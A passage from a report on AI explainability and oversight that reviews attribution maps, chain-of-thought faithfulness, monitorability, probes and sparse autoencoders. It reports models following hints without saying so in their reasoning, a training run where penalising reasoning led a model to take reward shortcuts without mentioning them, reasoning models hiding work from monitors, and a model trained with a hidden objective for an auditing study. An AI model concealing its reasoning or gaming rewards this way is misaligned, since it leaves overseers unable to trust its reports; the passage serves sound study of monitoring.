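The most direct test is to build a model that is already known to rely on particular features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, randomly labelled photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They altered the photographs that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area, so a network could be accurate only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

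A faithful map for these networks should place almost all its attribution in the altered area. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP came closest, averaging 69 per cent, but the altered area averaged 40 per cent of the picture, so random noise would have scored 40 per cent. The methods also tended to detect a watermark better than the absence of one, although a network can use either. SHAP did worse when the watermark was harder to see, although those are the faults people most need help finding.

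*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with 100 pairs of texts that differed by one edit. When the edit inserted text, SHAP ranked the internal model features affected by the edit above randomly chosen ones 79 per cent of the time. When the edit removed text, the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, the numbers many language networks use to set how much each word counts. They edited beer reviews so that only the words "a" and "the" revealed the label. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, but these words received 8.6 per cent of its attention, close to their 7.9 per cent share of the text.

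The planted cause has to be the one the model uses, which is hard to arrange. In *AttributionLab* (2023), a network reached 100 per cent accuracy by using planted objects at the edge of the picture and ignoring those in the centre. Zhou and colleagues found a related flaw in the debugging experiments with birds against the sky and dogs in bamboo. A network trained on those pictures could also do well from the animals alone. It was therefore unfair to score the methods against a mask that gives all the importance to the background, and they may have been better than their scores suggested.

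### When methods disagree about the same decision

In practice, people usually compare one method's attributions with another's. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

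The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures of agreement between methods. If one method's top three features are mud, wheels and turret, in that order, and another's are wheels, mud and size, they share two of the three, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists.

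Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to several models:

- One network used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the seven facts ran in partly opposite directions for several defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.
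- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings of image regions. This is not surprising, since Kernel SHAP is a form of LIME. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, pixel by pixel, was 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods compute different things, but a user who sees two maps still has to decide which to act on. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules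 of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

Choosing between maps by intuition is the most worrying of these habits. If one map highlights the turret and the other highlights the mud, someone who expects the model to rely on the turret will discard the map that could have exposed the fault. People can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so an assessor should be warier of maps from anyone who wants the model approved.

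### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods can't answer some common questions about a model. Let f be the model, x the input and xⱼ the value of feature j. The method compares x with a baseline μ, which may be a sample of typical cases or a single reference input, and gives feature j the attribution φⱼ. The theorem covers methods with two properties, which Shapley values and integrated gradients both have:

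- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for the baseline: φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from μ.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), then φⱼ is what the method would give for fⱼ alone.

The user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ in either direction. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously over this range and somewhat beyond it, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

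Now suppose the user wants to tell two behaviours apart, such as a rising score and a falling one. Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour correctly, and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that looks only at the attributions:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat it.

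For example, three models score vehicles as lorries using only their length. The vehicle being scored is 10 metres long, and the baseline vehicle is 4 metres long.

| | Score at 4 m | At 9 m | At 10 m | At 11 m | Attribution to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for all three models, but a slightly longer vehicle would score higher under Model A, lower under Model B and the same under Model C. A rule that answers "rising" with probability p for an attribution of 0.4 is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The full proof shows that such pairs exist for every attribution and every pair of behaviours, because the models'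 outputs outside the range can be chosen to give the same attribution.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature is irrelevant. If Model A scored the 4-metre vehicle at 0.6, the attribution would be zero, but the model would still respond the same way to small changes around 10 metres. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that nonetheless took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

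The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks on eight standard datasets, using attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because the features were single pixels and most people who read an attribution map care about whole regions.

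All these methods still give the right answer for a linear model, and a gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. Despite the theorem, attributions can also still be read literally, as one way of dividing up the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model's behaviour by running the model. A tester can find out how length affects the score by entering 9 and 11 metres and comparing the results. The method takes many more runs when features act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it could take about 20,000 runs to detect, with a success rate above 90 per cent, whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. At ten milliseconds each, the runs would take a little over three minutes, which is acceptable in a test laboratory but too long in a cockpit.

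### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) concludes that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it is wrong a tenth of the time, users can't tell which cases those are.

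An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear formula that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Even an accurate saliency map may explain too little. Rudin shows two maps of one dog photograph, for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look almost the same.

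The first step of this argument is too strong. An explanation of a single output can be true without reproducing the whole model. For example, a tester can truthfully report that removing the mud changed the label to "lorry". The argument is stronger against methods that fit a simple substitute model and present it as the original model's reasoning.

Her case also depends on readable models being accurate enough, and for data in tables there is good evidence that they are. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and past offences, predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so this comparison is little evidence about neural networks. Krishna and colleagues did test a neural network, and on the COMPAS data it and logistic regression were both 84 per cent accurate.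 On loan applicants, logistic regression scored 74 per cent and the neural network 70, a difference of eight people in a test set of 200. The readable model in the pneumonia study was also as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with.

Rudin's reason for expecting this is that a limited dataset usually allows many different models to perform about equally well, and the larger that group is, the more likely it is to contain a readable one. This makes a readable model worth looking for but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

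Critics reply that images and language are different, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but she points to a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. She describes such networks as "approximately as accurate" as the networks they were adapted from. The label really is based on these comparisons, but an opaque network still determines what counts as similar, so the user can see which sparrow's throat the bird's resembled but not in what respect.

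Some text classifiers first select a few words and then decide from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions on their doctored beer reviews, and both were over 97 per cent accurate, though the task was artificially easy. But the models often selected words irrelevant to the label along with the relevant ones, so even a built-in explanation can mislead. For open-ended work such as writing code or summarising reports, no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

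Insisting on a readable model therefore means giving up almost nothing for a system that scores loan applications, and the whole system for a language model. Rudin makes a modest proposal that suits this range. Anyone who introduces an opaque model would also have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that a buyer could see how much accuracy the opaque one adds.

### Criteria for robust explanations

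If readable models aren't available and nobody knows the right explanation, consistency may be the best evidence left. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) sets out two criteria for consistency. Here z is an input together with its output, X(z) is one method's explanation of it, and X̂(z) is another's. The distance d measures how different two explanations are, d′ measures how different two cases are, and φ translates one method's explanations into the other's format.

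*Explanation method robustness* concerns one method. It should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently:

- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

*Explanatory robustness* means that different methods meant to explain the same thing should agree on the same case, d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε, and should not agree when the cases differ. The thresholds depend on the context, and a weaker version occasionally allows different cases to share an explanation. Both criteria can also be used to compare whole models. Schuster and Boge would first check each method separately, because unreliable methods might agree by chance.

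Guided backpropagation violated the first criterion when it gave the same map for a trained network and a random one. The matching maps for the husky and the flute also violated it, and the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues found violated the second.

Schuster and Boge present the criteria as necessary and accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to show how often explanations that meet the criteria are right. Some are probably wrong, because closely related methods such as LIME and Kernel SHAP can share a mistake. Developers can also produce agreement between explanation methods by making it one of the goals of training a model, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).

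Requiring similar explanations for similar cases could count against a faithful method. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "horse" because of a small text tag, and after someone removes the tag, it gives the same label because of the rider. The two photographs are nearly identical, but a faithful attribution map should highlight the tag in the first and the rider in the second. An assessor could choose a threshold that allows this change, but only after learning that the tag matters.

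### What an overseer may infer

An attribution is most useful as a source of suspicions, which somebody then has to test on the model itself.

| What the attribution shows | What an overseer may infer | What needs a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights the ground | The ground may have affected the label and is worth investigating | Whether changing the ground changes the label |
| The map leaves the ground dark | Very little | Whether the model makes more errors on some kinds of ground |
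| Length has a positive score | The method credits length with part of the difference from the baseline | Whether a longer vehicle would score higher |
| Two unrelated methods agree | The result is less likely to be a quirk of one method | Whether the feature they agree on affects the output |

Some of these tests need no edited images. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using real examples in which a suspicious cue points to the wrong label. For the vehicle classifier, these would be lorries on mud. If it calls 60 out of 200 such lorries tanks, but only six out of 200 lorries on tarmac, there is strong reason to suspect that it relies on the mud, whatever the maps show. Edited photographs can then rule out other explanations, such as differences in weather or camera angle between the two groups.

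These direct tests work only for cues that somebody has thought of, so they can't replace attributions. But attribution maps that show no problems are weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults, given how often the methods missed planted ones. A vendor who claims that a model doesn't use race or background should support the claim with results from tests that change those features.

An overseer investigating a single strike may have only the attribution map that the operator saw. The overseer can tell from it what the system displayed, but not why the system assigned the label. To find that out, the overseer would have to rerun the system with the photograph altered.

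## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model's chain of thought often contains part of the computation that produced its answer, but it can also leave out whatever decided the answer. A reader can't detect such an omission from the text alone, although the text looks much easier to interpret than an attribution map because it is in ordinary language and seems to give the reasons for the answer in order.

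### How a model produces a chain of thought

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed series of layers, then adds the token to the text and starts again from the first layer. Developers originally got models to reason in writing by asking them to think step by step. They now train "reasoning models" to do it at length, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

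*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically works out that the third side is 13 cm, writes this down, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, the model can use it in later steps.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares a model's written reasoning to working memory. In language models as they are usually designed, results move only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it down. Very roughly, if a model has 60 layers and each can carry out one step, a calculation with 200 successive steps won't fit into a single pass, so some of it has to go through the text. On easier tasks, a model doesn't need to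 write out its reasoning, though it may still tend to.

The text can be incomplete for several reasons. On an easy question, the model may have settled on an answer before it writes anything. On a hard question, each pass through the model involves a huge number of calculations but produces only one token, and later passes can use some of the internal results that don't appear in the text. Training that rewards correct answers also doesn't reward a full account of how the model found them. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly gives a triangle's third side as 16 cm, then uses the correct 13 cm in the final sum without mentioning the change, so the written steps lead to a different answer from the one the model gave.

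### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants a known cause and checks whether it turns up in the reasoning, much as researchers planted watermarks in photographs to test attribution maps. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
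3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases kept at step 3 in which the model acknowledges the hint. If 150 of 500 answers switch to the hinted option and the model acknowledges the hint in 60 of those, the rate is 40 per cent. The rate excludes the other 350 questions because the hint didn't visibly change the answer.

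Some switches may be accidental, since almost any extra sentence can change a model's answer. With four options, about a third of random switches would be to the hinted option. The test is therefore more convincing when the hint changes many answers.

### What the tests have found

Barez and colleagues describe an early version of the test, from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt instead of adding a written hint. The correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the order of the options in their explanations, and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

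Those models came before reasoning models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice what it was in the earlier test. Young suggests that the rate rose because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criteria for acknowledgement were broader.

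The criteria made a large difference within Young's study, which scored the same cases in two ways. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, any match with a list of keywords, such as "professor said", counted, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
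|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

A model might write that a professor favours answer C, then argue for C on other grounds. The keyword method would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a judge checking whether the reasoning relies on the hint might not. A supplier who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore also state which hints and scoring method were used.

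By the stricter measure, models' written reasoning was least likely to show when they had deferred to an expert or to their own earlier answer. Military staff could easily supply both kinds of hint unintentionally. A commander might tell an AI assistant that a vehicle looks like a tank before asking it to review the evidence, or an officer might paste in the assistant's assessment from the day before.

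The newest measurements are less favourable when assistants read documents themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked each model for its views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave it a clue to the user's preference. The clue was either in the user's message or in a document the model received through a software tool. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

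The researchers then checked whether the model had recorded in its reasoning a decision to tailor its answer, which is stricter than mentioning the preference. They calculated how often a model followed the preference without recording the decision:

unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the model records the decision in 60 per cent of those, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without recording the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The questions were about opinions, so the figures may not apply to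 identifying vehicles. But an assistant that works through files and messages will receive most of its information through tools, where the models' written reasoning was less complete.

A hint may also make the written steps matter less. In the 2026 study *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, adding a hint to 100 questions sharply reduced the number of steps that affected the answer. This happened even for the 37 questions where the model gave the same answer without the hint.

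### Is leaving out the hint the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test does not distinguish an unfaithful account from an incomplete one. A chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe other steps that led to the answer.

To test this, they measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it receives question x and reasoning c. The question with the hint added is xₕ, and the reasoning the model writes in response to it is cₕ. Averaged over many questions:

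- direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

To measure the indirect effect, researchers remove the hint but keep the altered reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. If the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the altered reasoning, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the altered reasoning, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. In this case, the reasoning affects the answer more than the hint alone does, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

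With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, meaning that the reasoning made the hinted answer more likely. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and didn't only justify it afterward. Results for larger models were mixed. When the hint was in the data tags, the reasoning of one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, made the hinted answer less likely.

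They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90 per cent for one small model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. Sampling more chains made little difference for the small models when the hint was in a data tag or a visual mark. The automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions, but the main results held when they kept only reasoning that contained no hint words.

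These experiments show that the rest of a chain of thought can still be relevant when it doesn't mention the hint. But it may not explain why the model changed its answer. If the professor's opinion led the model to write a plausible chemical argument for C, the reader can check the chemistry but won't learn that the opinion influenced the argument. An operator also normally sees only one chain of thought, rather than 16.

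### When a penalty reached the reasoning

A developer who finds bad behaviour described in a model's reasoning may be tempted to penalise such passages in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task.

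*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Discussion of shortcuts, judged by the frequency of related words | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

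The problem appeared to be shrinking fast in the model's reasoning but growing in its solutions. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning had lost much, but not all, of its value as evidence.

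In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. But the evidence is only one small run and one comparison.

The result makes sense because a model can reduce a penalty on its written reasoning either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training reinforces either change. Similarly, if a squadron docked technicians' pay for every fault they recorded in the maintenance log, they would soon record fewer faults whether or not the aircraft had improved.

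Korbak and colleagues warn that less direct pressure could have a similar effect. Training a model to give answers that people like may also change its reasoning, because some of the same weights produce both. Pressure to shorten the reasoning could remove steps that a reader needs.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models explicitly for monitorability improved both monitorability and faithfulness. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing or will do. Whether the gains persist after further training is still unknown. An assessor therefore needs the developer to disclose any reward or penalty that acted on the reasoning, including one applied by mistake.

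### Useful but fragile, or no explanation at all?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that developers should use written reasoning for oversight while it lasts. The most serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning, and current models do much of that planning in text. Models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack" before misbehaving. Written reasoning can also expose faults in a test. The agents' transcripts exposed such faults after the Hugging Face break-in.

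They don't claim it catches everything. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that a model is safe. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought shouldn't count as an explanation without further checks. They say an explanation must follow sound steps, contain reasons that affected the answer, and disclose the relevant causes. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

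Their example of a self-driving car shows how written reasoning can mislead maintainers. The car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, and the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault is in the classification.

The two positions are compatible enough that Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers. Both groups accept that the written reasoning is incomplete. Korbak and colleagues mostly defend using it to detect signs of a problem, while Barez and colleagues mostly criticise using it to explain how the model reached its answer. It can be useful for the first purpose even if it fails at the second, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though it can't show what started a fire.

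It is less certain how long written reasoning will keep revealing problems. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By September, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* on safety researchers' concern that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text.

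By November, OpenAI had become more pessimistic about monitoring models through their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models work without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain design changes, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. The researchers call these two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better tend to be more able to work without written reasoning.

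This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to reveal its reasoning, because a task that needed written steps last year may not need them now. A model may still write out steps it no longer needs, so its visible reasoning may not disappear suddenly. But results for one version don't reliably predict results for the next. Cheng points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew it had very strong control over its reasoning, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

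### What the reasoning is worth to an assessor

Written reasoning can help testers spot bad conduct even if it is often incomplete. Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000 tasks in a trial and breaks its rules in 20 of them. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and flags 14 of those 20 tasks, along with 30 harmless ones. The testers then examine 44 transcripts instead of 1,000 and find most of the violations. The 956 tasks that the monitor didn't flag include six violations, a rate of about 0.6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent overall.

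If the model mentioned fewer of its violations and the monitor caught only eight, the rate among the unflagged tasks would be about 1.2 per cent. The monitor would still save time, but the lack of a flag would be much weaker evidence that a task contained no violation. Testers can measure how much the reasoning helps by running the monitor with and without it. When Gema and colleagues did so, the reasoning detectably helped one monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message. With the older GPT-4o-mini, it also helped when the preference came through a tool.

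Investigators looking into a single decision need more, because they have to know what caused it. Suppose an assistant recommends a strike, and its written reasoning cites the vehicle's tracks and position but not the commander's earlier remark that it looked like a tank. The remark may still have affected the recommendation, so investigators would have to rerun the case without the remark to find out. If the assistant had written that it was deferring to the commander, they would have a much better lead, though they should still check it.

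They also need the reasoning itself, which may differ from the explanation the operator saw. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. A log of only the final answers would omit most of this evidence.

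## Can looking inside a model support an assessment?

An assessor with access to a model's weights can run it and record its activations, the numbers its neurons produce as it processes an input. These can reveal influences that a chain of thought leaves out, and developers now use them in tests before release. The recordings can point to a hidden fault, but no current method can show that a model has none.

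### Probes and interventions

Suppose testers suspect that the vehicle classifier detects mud. They run it on 500 photographs with mud and 500 without, record the activations a₁ to aₙ in one layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups:

score = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A linear probe is a simple model trained on the activations of one layer of a classifier, for example to separate photographs that show mud from those that don't. If the probe also separates new photographs correctly, the layer contains information about mud. The classifier may still not use that information when it assigns a label.

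To find out whether it does, testers can intervene. The numbers w₁ to wₙ define a direction among the activations. If u is that direction scaled to a length of 1, testers can remove whatever lies along it and let the classifier finish its calculation from the result:

a′ = a − (a · u)u

If removing u, the direction associated with mud, changes the label from "tank" to "lorry", and removing random directions does not, the mud probably influenced the label. Testers can also strengthen the concept by adding a multiple of u, a method called steering. Like deleting pixels, a large intervention can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. The direction may also carry information about something that usually accompanies mud, such as rain.

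A probe takes so little computation that a system could run one on every input. But testers have to first choose a concept and label examples of it, so a probe can't find a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders and the comparison at Google DeepMind

Sparse autoencoders don't need a concept chosen in advance. They rest on the idea of superposition, that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In an illustration from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with 10,000 neurons has nearly 50 million such pairs.

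A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these combinations. It approximates the list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + … + hₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each h is the strength of that feature for this input. There are many more features than neurons, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one input. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford blog post, describes the directions as a dictionary of candidate features. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another language model reads the texts that activate each one most and labels it.

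A sparse autoencoder can approximate x closely without finding the features the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than probes at detecting harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2. They trained both methods on 4,046 requests, some of which included jailbreaks (instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training). They then tested both on 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training examples. They expected the autoencoder to outperform the probes on these requests,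 because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the new datasets, where it still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

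The autoencoder did help the researchers find a fault in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar differences before training the final probe, which might otherwise have learned them. But autoencoders may not be necessary even for this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such accidental patterns about as well with simpler methods.

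### How Claude added 36 and 59

Probes and features show what information is present in a model, while circuit tracing is meant to show how the model turns one piece of information into another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons, and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. They then removed the weak links to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the main steps.

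When Claude added 36 and 59, the graph had two main paths:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92".
- The other worked out the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5".

The two paths together gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

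The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test their main conclusions from it on Claude itself. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when Claude added 36 to 1959 to work out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, Claude's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed as they expected from the graph, which is good evidence that the feature helped produce that digit.

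A medical example is closer to what an assessor would need. Given a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Claude recommended asking whether she had visual disturbances. The graph linked this recommendation to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that the description didn't name. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented. The researchers describe this as a simple textbook case and warn against trusting medical answers on the basis of such tools.

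### Searching for a planted objective

In these examples, the researchers already knew which answer they wanted to explain, but auditors often have to find out whether anything is wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this. They used the idea of a reward model, which is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things users wouldn't want.

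Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed.

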